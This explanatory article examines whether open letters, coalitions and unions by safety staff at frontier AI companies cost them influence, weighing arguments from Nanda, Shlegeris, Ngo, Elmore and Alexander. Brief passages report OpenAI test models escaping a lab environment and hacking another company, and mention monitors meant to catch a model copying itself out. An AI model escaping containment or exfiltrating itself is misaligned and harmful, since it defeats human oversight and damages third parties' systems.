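# Whether Organized Safety Pressure Costs AI Company Staff Their Influence

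## What safety staff do inside AI companies and what organized pressure means

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. They employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the risks of their own models. Since 2023 some of these staff, along with colleagues in other jobs, have acted together to push their employers toward slower or more careful development, using open letters, coalitions and talk of unions. People who worry about AI risk disagree on whether this helps. Some expect managers to respond by trusting safety teams less, hiring fewer applicants who resemble the organizers and keeping critics away from decisions. Others think safety staff have so little influence when they work quietly that they would lose very little by organizing.

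### The work

A company first trains a frontier model on a cluster of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. The company then adjusts the model, tests it and releases it to customers.

Safety staff work at every stage of a model's development and release. Before training, they estimate what the new model might be able to do and what precautions it would need. Later they run evaluations, sets of tasks that test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend and how to notice when it doesn't. Engineers build filters that block dangerous requests, and after release other staff watch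 for misuse. Safety staff also have to contain models during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's systems, as Gold (2026) recounts in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Some safety staff do policy work. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, had led a team that thought about policies to help the company and society prepare for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Social media companies tried something similar earlier. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic workers to build safeguards into their platforms.

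Many safety staff also belong to the safety community, a wider network of researchers, funders, nonprofits and online forums concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and was a large early funder of work on AI risk. An employee can do safety work without ties to either, and some people with such ties work on making models more capable.

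### Four channels of influence

Insider influence is employees' ability to change company decisions through access, advice, research or formal approval. Safety staff exercise it through information, the research agenda, formal sign-off and personal trust.

Information is one source of safety staff's influence. They run the tests, so they often learn what a new model can do before anyone in management does, and what they choose to measure and report affects what executives know when making decisions. Brookings similarly argues that technical staff in general are closest to the technology, may spot flaws before leaders do, and know which fixes might help and which would backfire. To have this influence, safety staff need access to the unreleased model, their colleagues' results, and the documents and chat channels in which plans take shape.

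Staff also influence a company through what they choose to study. A team that spends a year on a method for detecting deception in a model gives the company a tool it would otherwise lack, and product teams may adopt it simply because it exists. But experiments on large models need chips, and executives decide who gets them, so a team without computing power can't do much with a good idea.

Formal sign-off requires a particular person or group to review the evidence before the company trains or releases a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders may approve or reject. Such a rule guarantees that safety staff are heard but leaves the final decision with executives. Brookings doubts that any one employee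 can stop the release of a model they think is too risky.

Influence through personal trust is harder for outsiders to measure because it usually goes unrecorded. An executive who respects a researcher's judgment may call her before a launch, invite her to a meeting she has no formal right to attend, or delay a release by a week because she sounds worried.

Executives can stop trusting and consulting safety staff at any time, without announcing it or giving a reason. Access to information and influence over the research agenda are nearly as easy to take away, since a manager can narrow permissions or move people and chips to another project as an ordinary decision. Staff keep what they already know or have published. Formal sign-off is harder to get around. The company can rewrite its own policy or overrule the reviewers, but either step tends to leave a trace that employees, journalists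 or regulators may find.

Employees also have bargaining power because they are hard to replace. According to the Brookings commentary, an AI technologist once said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but standout researchers still receive packages of $5 million or more a year, and losing them can be fatal to a lab. However, the commentary treats the people who build AI as one group. A company may find it easier to do without a researcher who tests models for danger than without one who makes them more capable. If so, safety staff have less of this bargaining power than the pay figures suggest.

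### Organized pressure and its forms

Organized pressure means two or more employees acting together to change company policy. American labor law sets the same threshold for "concerted activity". Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favors organizing, remarks that two employees standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would count. The definition excludes one person's resignation, a private conversation between one researcher and an executive, and a lone whistleblower taking documents to a journalist.

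The mildest form of organized pressure is an internal memo or a joint appeal to executives. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, says that in September 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss how to raise awareness of AI risk, and some asked their top executives to pause development. Such talk becomes organized pressure once the group takes a shared request to someone who can grant it. Because the request stays inside the company, executives can accept or reject it without a public argument.

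A public letter is not private in that way. JS Tan, an organizer and co-author of a book on tech workers' activism, told Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that the wider tech workers' movement adopted the open letter as its general strategy after Google staff used one to oppose a military contract. The best-known early example at AI companies is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that they asked for more transparency and stronger whistleblower protection. In February 2026 more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous, signed a letter supporting their competitor Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous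 weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) suggested that the letter could put pressure on the signatories' own employers to set the same limits.

Whether a staff letter counts as pressure on management depends partly on whom it addresses. "Pacing the Frontier", the largest of the staff letters, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among its signatories. A letter signed by company leaders is at most a weak example of employees putting pressure on management.

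Staff can also form a coalition, which lasts longer than any single letter. The main one devoted to AI safety is the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reports that it began as a skunk works project, a small effort outside official structures, to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media on 10 September 2026, about two days after a widely noticed resignation at Anthropic. She told AI company workers that they might be asking whether to leave too, and urged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten adds that the Coalition already supports employees who want to organize and is exploring other ways to do so, which might draw on labor law without becoming a recognized union. Neither account gives the number of members.

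Older coalitions of tech workers formed around other causes. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google and a core organizer of the Tech Workers Coalition, told KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) that he became an activist because he objected to Google's business with Israel. These groups now take positions on AI as well. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), the Alphabet Workers Union, the Tech Workers Coalition and other signatories call on Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. They worry mostly about what customers, armies and police forces do with AI, while the safety community worries more about models that escape human control. The two agendas overlap in places.

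A union is a more formal step and is rare in this industry. KQED describes Silicon Valley's white-collar workers as largely detached from organized labor. In the United States, a union that wins a majority of the workforce in a secret ballot can compel the company to bargain, but not to agree to anything. The blog Astral Codex Ten doesn't expect AI staff to form majority unions, partly because such unions face tighter limits on campaigning over issues other than working conditions. It proposes smaller bodies without official recognition, which could call themselves a "research council" if "union" sounded too hostile. Such a body might demand that a company disclose how it divides its computing power, or that it admit outside evaluators (independent organizations that examine its models or practices) by a fixed date.

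The most extreme form of organized pressure is refusal to work, which includes strikes, joint refusal of a particular project and the threat of mass resignation. Astral Codex Ten describes a thought experiment in which researchers at OpenAI decline to build a model whose design makes it harder to monitor, after colleagues at Anthropic promise to do the same. OpenAI's staff did threaten to leave en masse in November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, and the threat helped to bring him back. This shows that a joint threat can be powerful at such a company, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a smaller group of safety staff made one against the chief executive's wishes.

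### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their standard names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which is exit, or try to change it, which is voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Hirschman argued that the possibility of leaving lends weight to a complaint, but that the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organization loses the arguments they would have made. Jan Leike chose exit when he left OpenAI in May 2024 for what Fortune (2024) called basically the same job at Anthropic. Exit can also be a form of voice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public statement that neither his former company nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). A company can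 use equity to discourage people who leave from criticizing it. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI, told TIME that he had signed a promise not to disparage the company in order to keep the right to sell his equity, though OpenAI later said it did not intend to enforce such agreements.

### Backlash and retaliation

Retaliation means punishing a particular employee for speaking up, for instance by dismissal, demotion or a worse appraisal. The signatories of the 2024 letter, as published by VentureBeat, wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". A related harm is sidelining, in which the critic keeps the job but loses the meetings, projects or reporting lines that lead to decisions. Researchers call it a chilling effect when colleagues say less because they have seen a punishment, or believe they have.

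Management backlash is broader than retaliation. It covers any response to organized pressure that leaves safety staff with less trust, access or standing, and it can affect people who took no part. Suppose twenty employees sign a letter. If the company fires one of them for signing, that is retaliation. If it closes off test results to the whole safety team, or starts marking down job applicants with ties to the safety community (affiliation screening), an evaluator who refused to sign also loses influence because of what the organizers did.

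Backlash is also harder to prove than a dismissal, which has a date, a name and sometimes a lawsuit. Lost trust may show only in a missing invitation, and managers can have other reasons for not inviting someone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" there. He had no access to what happened behind the scenes, and he dated the change partly to the board crisis of November 2023, which the directors, not the staff, had set off. Even if he was right that safety staff lost standing, it may not have been a response to organizing.

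### Main events, November 2023 to November 2026

- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman; he returns within days, and three directors focused on AGI safety lose their seats.
- **April 2024:** OpenAI dismisses two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI and joins Anthropic.
- **4 June 2024:** Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".
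- **23 October 2024:** Miles Brundage announces his departure from OpenAI.
- **9 February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma announces his resignation from Anthropic, a date that Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) records.
- **11 February 2026:** Zoë Hitzig resigns from OpenAI in a New York Times essay.
- **27 February 2026:** Axios reports the letter by more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
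- **Week of 20 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that two of its test models hacked another company.
- **28 July 2026:** More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **7 or 8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon publicly resigns from Anthropic.
- **10 September 2026:** Pamela Mishkin announces the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.
- **12 September 2026:** Dario Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower improvement of AI capabilities.
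- **October 2026:** OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers whom it accuses of leaking, according to Astral Codex Ten.

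## The case that organizing costs safety staff their influence

The case against organizing starts with managers' ability to withdraw most of safety staff's influence without breaking any rule. If a letter or a union drive convinces managers that the safety team causes trouble, the organizers may win a promise or a week of news coverage while everyone on the team loses some say over future models.

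People, including some AI company employees, have made this case mostly in forum posts and comments. Few discuss unions or joint letters directly. The rest write about individual public statements or how a handful of worried employees should behave, so readers have to infer what they would think of organizing.

### What a tolerated minority could do

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety techniques, imagines a careless company in a hurry. The company occasionally talks about AI risk, but only ten of its employees worry much about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers never intended. These ten have little political capital and must "tread lightly". The company tolerates them because that is easier than firing them.

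Even so, Shlegeris thinks they could lower the risk substantially. They could collect concrete evidence of dangerous behavior and use it to win over colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and do alignment research. He guesses they might get 3 percent of the company's computing power. Whatever they add to other people's work has to take those people almost no effort, since colleagues will undo anything that slows them down, but the safety staff can build systems as complicated as they like within their own team.

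Some commenters under *Ten people on the inside* thought 3 percent was generous. One assumed that ten people would be 1 percent of the research staff, then lowered the estimate to about 0.3 percent because the company would value their work less than other research. That commenter still thought a team could do useful safety work on that budget, but doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much.

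Shlegeris doesn't mention letters or unions in the essay, so he only implies a view of them. The ten keep their jobs because they cause the company less trouble than firing them would. A public campaign makes them more trouble to keep but also more trouble to fire, since reporters would notice. A manager who wants to avoid both problems has a reason to keep the ten on the payroll and give them less to do.

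### Internal persuasion in place of public statements

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau urged employees who think the AI race is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction to say so publicly and support a ban on AGI. Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. He thought that if he made such a statement, probably either nobody would notice, or people at DeepMind would notice, resent the trouble it might bring, and become harder for him to influence.

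He worried that senior figures would start to see safety researchers as a whole as "radical troublemakers", which would make it harder to win over the executives whose decisions matter. He wasn't worried that companies would fire people for organizing, because a dismissal risks creating a martyr. He was sure that safety researchers' reputation had already suffered in this way to some extent, and cited the waves of safety staff who had left OpenAI and what many people perceived as an attempted coup there. Those examples are weak evidence about organizing, because they were resignations and a board decision.

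Nanda preferred to work inside the company. He suggested writing a memo and trying to get colleagues to discuss it, or posting the most credible examples of alarming AI behavior in popular internal channels. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said they voiced strong criticism of AI development fairly regularly within the company, with few social consequences, but didn't expect the same to be true at its competitors.

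Nanda's choice also depends on what he thinks of a ban. He doubted that governments would adopt one or carry it out well, so he had little to gain by asking for it. Someone who rated its chances higher could accept everything he wrote about managers and still speak out. His comments bear on organizing only indirectly, because Bagiński and Buteau wanted many employees to speak, while Nanda was weighing how a statement would harm the speaker and the speaker's colleagues.

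### Distrust of safety teams

An executive who wants frank advice about a model has to believe that the advice will stay private. If she thinks an evaluator's memo might end up in an open letter, she may ask for the next assessment by phone, have a lawyer read it first, or set the release date before she hears the team's test results.

Some managers already have little patience with the safety community. Fortune named Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who considered its fears overhyped in 2024, and a manager who shares their opinion may see a staff letter as confirming it. Other managers may respect the community's concerns but still think the work requires trust. In October 2026 OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust", in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers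 after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They were defending three dismissals that they attributed to the mishandling of sensitive information, and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part.

If distrust were growing, insiders would see executives bring in the safety team later, ask for fewer written assessments, and send lawyers or communications staff to technical reviews. These changes would point to backlash if they came soon after a letter and didn't also affect product teams.

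### Affiliation screening

A hiring manager can't know whether an applicant will one day sign a petition, but she can see that the applicant ran an effective altruism group or writes on a safety forum. If she associates those things with trouble, she may count them against the applicant. Some of the people rejected would have joined the safety team, and others would have been engineers in other departments who took the team's side in arguments. Current safety staff would lose support gradually, as colleagues left and the company replaced them with less sympathetic people.

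A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?*, a forum post that proposes a union across AI companies, stated this worry most directly, writing that if safety-minded people become "tagged" as wanting to slow the company down, hiring teams will probably start to filter many of them out. The commenter had talked to a couple of people at AI companies and suspected that many engineers might want to move as fast as their leaders, or faster, because they enjoy working on cutting-edge technology or own shares. If so, safety staff could become known as a faction that wants a slowdown but lacks the numbers to get one.

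A commenter on Shlegeris's essay similarly predicted that a company might conclude that people who worry about misalignment "constantly cause problems" and decide never to hire them. Neither commenter gave an example of a company that had done so.

The clearest sign of screening would be recruiters rejecting applicants with ties to the safety community while accepting others with the same skills. Other signs might be interviewers starting to ask for opinions on slowing AI down, or applicants deleting affiliations from their résumés. A fall in safety hires would be much weaker evidence, because the company might have cut its budget, or the dispute that led to the organizing might have discouraged good candidates from applying.

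### Restricted information

A manager who fears a leak or another letter can respond by letting fewer people see test results, plans and internal discussions. The commenter who predicted that a company might stop hiring people worried about misalignment also said that such limits would keep a safety team from auditing risky projects itself. It would have to find someone on each project's team to do it. In the extreme case the commenter imagined, AI would automate so much of the work that a tiny trusted group could build the most powerful systems while the rest of the company, including its safety staff, knew nothing about them.

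Restricted information has other common causes. One reply to that comment was that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organization with more than a thousand people, unless the company works to prevent it. Commercial secrecy matters too. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, DeepMind and OpenAI began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish, as they started to sell products. This was before any of the staff letters. A former OpenAI employee recalled that most comments from reviewers outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and that this affected which projects people were willing to take on.

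An observer could test whether organizing was the cause by comparing safety researchers with equally senior colleagues who work on making models more capable. If both groups lost the same access in the same month, ordinary secrecy is the likelier explanation. Contacts outside the company are harder to compare, because safety researchers have more reason than most to talk to outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organizations. OpenAI denies the allegation.

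### Sidelining of critics

If managers expect a critic to use every decision in the next campaign, they have a motive to keep the critic away from decisions, and an ordinary reorganization lets them do so. They can move the critic under a supervisor with less authority, give a sensitive project to someone else, or stop renewing an informal invitation. The critic may eventually resign, and the company can call the departure voluntary.

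As a small example of how this could work, Nanda expected an employee who embarrassed the company on a podcast to lose permission to speak to the media, perhaps after a warning, and to risk dismissal only if they carried on against instructions. He considered this normal for a large company that cares about its image. One of his critics in the discussion thought that a company that silenced researchers for casually agreeing with prominent scientists about the danger was unlikely to listen to them on anything important.

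An observer would look for a critic who kept the same title and salary but had fewer projects, less computing power and no place at meetings that colleagues of the same rank still attended. It would also help to know what happened to quieter members of the same team, because if a reorganization moved all of them down too, the company may have lost interest in their subject.

### Why staff who did not organize may pay too

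A manager who reads a staff letter learns something about the people who signed it, and also that others on the team might sign the next one, though she can't tell which. Anonymous signatures, which some Google and OpenAI employees used in February 2026, protect the signers from retaliation but make this problem worse. If a manager knows that 8 of the 40 people on a safety team signed a letter, but not which 8, the chance that any particular member signed is one in five. If she wants three of them at a confidential launch meeting, the chance that at least one of the three signed is about one half. Leaving all three out does her little harm in the short run, and she doesn't have to accuse anybody.

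Her suspicion can extend beyond the team for the same reason. If the known organizers belong to the safety community, she may associate organizing with that community and become warier of an engineer in another department who also belongs to it.

Managers don't always reason this way. A researcher they know well, with a long record of discretion, may keep her access whatever her colleagues sign. An employee who openly criticized the letter might gain trust, which would give safety staff an incentive to disown one another. Nanda himself stressed that large companies consist of many groups that don't act together. The people who decide whether a researcher may talk to journalists are different from those who decide how to train a model, and irritating the first group may not affect the second.

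### Ngo's argument about power-seeking

Richard Ngo gave a more general reason to be suspicious of the safety community. While working at OpenAI, but speaking only for himself, he argued that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. He was not accusing its members of selfishness. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence within governments and corporations, and favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups because it cared so much about effectiveness, felt unusual urgency and focused on elites.

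Ngo also argued that the world has strong defences against anyone who appears to be gathering power. These defences often operate whatever the stated motives, because people know that others often invent justifications afterwards and so look at who would end up with more power. He listed reactions that AI safety had already provoked, including criticism of its billionaire donors, news stories that treated it as a conspiracy, and the growth of an accelerationist movement devoted to open-source AI. He didn't think such reactions had to be avoided at all costs, and warned that people easily overrate bad publicity. But he expected damage to the community's reputation to accumulate and to encourage an "us vs them" mentality.

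Ngo was writing about society at large, and his examples don't include employee organizing. His account could still describe how an executive sees a coalition whose members belong to the same outside network, help hire one another and now want a say over releases. But it doesn't support Nanda's advice. Ngo recommended work that informs the public, because people are much less likely to see it as an attempt to gain power. By that standard, a letter that anyone can read might arouse less suspicion than a group of like-minded employees quietly building relationships with executives.

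### Why lost trust may return slowly

People usually come to trust a colleague by taking small risks and seeing what happens. An executive shows a researcher an unfinished plan, it doesn't leak, and next time she shows him a little more. Once she stops sharing plans, he has no chance to show that he is discreet, so even a mistaken suspicion can last for years. A company's mistaken suspicions about job applicants can last for the same reason, since it never finds out how the people it turned away would have behaved.

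Restrictions also tend to outlast the dispute that produced them, because somebody has to ask for wider access and whoever grants it will take the blame if there's a leak. Nanda described permission to speak to the media as a repeated game, in which an employee who causes a mess doesn't get permission again. Trust could recover faster if the executives changed or if the organizers turned out to be right.

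### Whether the argument forbids ever speaking up

Some critics of this case reply that quiet insiders have little influence to lose. Others could accept that insiders have influence but object that safety staff will always have a reason to wait, because they will always have some access to protect. They may still be waiting when the company releases a model they believe is dangerous.

People who make the case respond partly by distinguishing between methods. Nanda wanted safety teams to work at changing opinion inside their companies, so he wasn't telling researchers to keep quiet. His main opponent in that discussion partly agreed, saying that for researchers without a public profile, earnest and courageous attempts to shift the internal culture were probably even better than public statements. Several employees who write an internal memo together are applying organized pressure, so Nanda's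 objection is mainly to publicity. The commenter's fear that hiring teams would filter people out also applies to internal organizing, because managers can remember the names on an internal petition too.

Others argue that staff should wait for a better moment. Under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post urging AI company employees to quit, one participant argued that concerned workers should stay so that they are ready when many of their colleagues press for a pause. One reply said a strike now "would just get you fired" but might accomplish something in a year or two. Another participant answered that the time for a pause had already come.

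The argument for waiting works only if its supporters can say what they're waiting for. They usually mention clearer evidence that models are dangerous, or more colleagues willing to act. By the autumn of 2026, the escape of OpenAI's test models and the letter signed by more than 1,000 employees had provided some of both. Anyone who still advised patience then would need another reason, such as a belief that executives had become more willing to listen.

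Delay also has a drawback, as the commenter on unions pointed out. When employees leave for a company that takes safety more seriously, fewer like-minded colleagues remain, so the companies where joint action would matter most may have the fewest people left to take it.

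## The case that quiet insiders have little influence to lose

Patience makes sense only if safety staff have influence worth protecting, and many people who worry about AI risk doubt that they do. Some think commercial pressure determines the large decisions whatever the staff advise. Some think companies change the people who join them far more than the reverse. Others point to careful critics who lost their jobs anyway. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more hopeful. He thinks managers can't risk losing many researchers at once, so employees who act together should be able to win concessions that none could win alone.

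These views often come up together but lead to different advice. Someone convinced that a company can't be persuaded has a reason to resign, which is different from a reason to organize.

### Commercial pressure and cheap advice

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told effective altruists to quit their jobs at frontier companies. She saw no way for one new employee to influence a company of 1,000 people that had duties to investors and was "locked in a death race". In 2016 she had favored putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, because a newcomer to a small organization might help set its standards and culture. She thought that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT came out, when the companies had a method that worked, a valuable product and rivals to beat.

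By September 2026 the pressures on executives had grown. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause, and faced competitive models from Chinese start-ups. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they took their request to the US government. Presumably many of them doubted that persuading their own employer would be enough. This evidence concerns slowing down, the biggest concession staff could ask for, and tells us much less about smaller requests.

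Some critics think even small requests fail. Under *Ten people on the inside*, one commenter wrote that Shlegeris far overestimated the influence of worried staff at a careless company in a hurry. Another, citing experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that such staff could do without making somebody else's work harder, since even asking for information means bothering a busy colleague. A third said that complicated software often only just works, and that its builders then move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer them a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it. The same commenter thought that 3 percent of a company's computing power, Shlegeris's guess at the worried employees' budget, was probably more than OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team, and OpenAI hadn't kept that promise. When Jan Leike, who led that team with Ilya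 Sutskever, left the company, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune reported.

One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, so the Google commenter was generalizing from an unusually hard case. The Google commenter also made an exception for a safety team that later reviews records of how the company's own staff use its models. This would slow down few people, and the team could add analyses that managers wanted. Another participant suggested safeguards that improve the product, such as software that catches users' attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

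The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Shlegeris assumes that colleagues will undo anything that slows them down, so he could accept most of what his critics say about companies. The two sides disagree about how much danger a small measure can remove. If a modest monitoring system would catch a model trying to copy itself out of the company, then the people able to install it have influence to lose, even if no executive would delay a release for them.

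Staff may also sometimes lack good proposals. A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said that many policies pushed by safety people, including some of the employee's own, had been mostly for show. This person could name only a few concrete policies they really wished OpenAI would adopt, above all better security. Organizing wouldn't help with this, since a union with no clear demand has little to bargain for.

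In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander called it "kind of trivial" that AI companies are open to persuasion. He wrote that they already have alignment teams and presumably hold budget meetings to decide how much those teams should get, so a good argument could affect the outcome. His case for organizing therefore can't depend on quiet work being useless.

### How companies change the people who join them

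A worried researcher might join a company to change it and gradually come to see things as her managers do. Elmore thinks this is what normally happens: "The influence goes entirely the other way." She was especially concerned that people don't criticize the companies. Some can't because they signed confidentiality agreements. Others stay silent because they want to be able to get a job there later, want to cooperate with friends who work there, or trust their friends' opinion that the companies are good. On this account, the companies affect what people say even before hiring them.

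A commenter on Elmore's post, who took no position on whether anyone should work at the companies, thought people underestimate how much money, power and prestige sway their judgment. The commenter suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone, because any influence one person has is influence someone else receives. But we can't infer from this who is mistaken, since a few executives or a few stubborn researchers may do most of the influencing. And a researcher whose colleagues change her more than she changes them could still have got a useful safeguard installed.

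Others who advise engineers against these jobs worry more about the work than about the worker's opinions. They point out that companies use research on controlling models to build better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was a breakthrough in making chatbots marketable. A researcher could keep all her convictions and still spend her days helping the company move faster.

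Jacob Coxon's explanation of why worried people stay, as told in NDTV's *The Insider's Warning*, supports this argument less than it might seem to. He wrote that most people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the danger and were "locked in a race to get there first". On his account, Anthropic's staff kept building because they feared a less careful company would win, not because Anthropic had talked them out of their fears. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, similarly told colleagues on leaving that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur, though he didn't say which actions he meant.

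Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that after Coxon resigned, key members of staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view that the companies might be racing toward catastrophe. The company evidently hadn't changed them so much that they no longer saw the danger or dared to mention it. Elmore could answer that they had waited a long time. The Irish Times quoted an Anthropic employee's message that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying" in a group chat, which suggests that the opinion was common in private before it became respectable in public.

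Newcomers can accommodate a company in very small ways. When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he published his views on safety-minded people working at frontier companies. Before publishing the post, he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff. He also showed it to Open Philanthropy, and he was speaking only for himself, so this was ordinary courtesy and poor evidence of corruption. Still, Elmore worries about many small courtesies like this, none of which would look like a surrender on its own.

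The commenter on Elmore's post suggested that an employee could live well below her salary, so that she could afford to leave, and keep enough friends outside the company that quitting wouldn't isolate her. She could also announce in advance what would make her reconsider the job and what would make her resign, and regularly check whether her opinions were drifting. Nobody in the discussion knew how well this would work. But someone who had taken all these precautions would also find it easier to join a strike, and colleagues who meet outside company channels might notice one another's drift sooner than their own. People who defend working at the companies add that such friendships can also spread concern about safety, since a researcher who builds more capable models may take the danger more seriously if she has lunch every day with someone who worries about it.

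### Whether silence protects

Nanda's advice assumes that an employee who raises objections quietly will keep her job and her access. If managers get rid of quiet critics too, she gives up the chance of public support by staying quiet and gains little protection in return.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. According to CNN (2026), OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't tell whether her objection led to the firing.

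The dismissals of three safety researchers at OpenAI in October 2026 have aroused similar suspicion. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought OpenAI's reported reasons were weak and "probably pretextual". He noted that they differed for each person even though all three lost their jobs in simultaneous meetings, and that OpenAI later spoke of a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. Alexander goes further and thinks that the accusations of leaking now look false, and that OpenAI most likely punished people close to a leak to make a point. On his account, keeping secrets didn't protect the researchers, though the case has nothing to do with quiet critics if OpenAI is right.

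Alexander also warns that employees who follow the usual advice to try internal channels first may lose the option of speaking anonymously later. If their complaint goes nowhere and they leak documents, they are easy to identify because the company remembers who complained. That is a reason to plan ahead, and perhaps to get a lawyer before complaining, but it doesn't show that managers punish the complaint itself.

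A few dismissals at companies with thousands of employees are weak evidence of how risky quiet criticism is. To judge that, we'd need to know how many quiet critics kept their jobs and how organizers with similar records fared. Suppose, for illustration, that quiet critics had a 5 percent chance of losing their jobs in a given year and organizers had a 15 percent chance. Quiet critics could still be fired, but their risk would be two thirds lower. Some companies may also tolerate internal criticism better than others, as the Anthropic employee in Nanda's discussion thought.

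### Fear of losing researchers together

Alexander made his general case for organizing in November 2026, arguing that union fights are hardest where an employer can replace everyone who joins, as a coffee chain can replace its baristas. Organizers there depend on legal protection, which employers sometimes ignore. Few people can do frontier AI research, so he argued that an AI company would want to negotiate with a dozen top researchers who threatened to leave, even if the law didn't require it to. He values good researchers at tens of millions of dollars each and expects companies to avoid firing dozens of them at once, partly because they are worth so much and partly because the firings would make national news. He concedes that a company can hire replacements during a strike and then decline to take the strikers back, but he doubts that it could find enough replacements.

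Alexander also thinks an organization could do things that a respected adviser can't. Antitrust authorities scrutinize agreements between unions less than agreements between companies, so employees might negotiate a joint slowdown that their executives couldn't. Such a slowdown would address the fear of rivals that keeps people at Anthropic building. Alexander admits that a deal between two companies' employees would have limited value, since Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead, and that parts of the idea may be borderline legal. He hopes that other companies would support such an agreement, or that governments would take it as a starting point.

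Alexander thinks staff who already trust their leaders should organize too. Companies struggle to make believable promises about safety because nobody inside can enforce them. Outsiders have more reason to believe an executive's promise if employees would protest publicly when it was broken. To recruit colleagues who don't worry about misalignment, he would start with the automation of AI research, which threatens their own jobs. He wants staff to act soon because this automation could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027, and a company that no longer needs them has no reason to fear their leaving.

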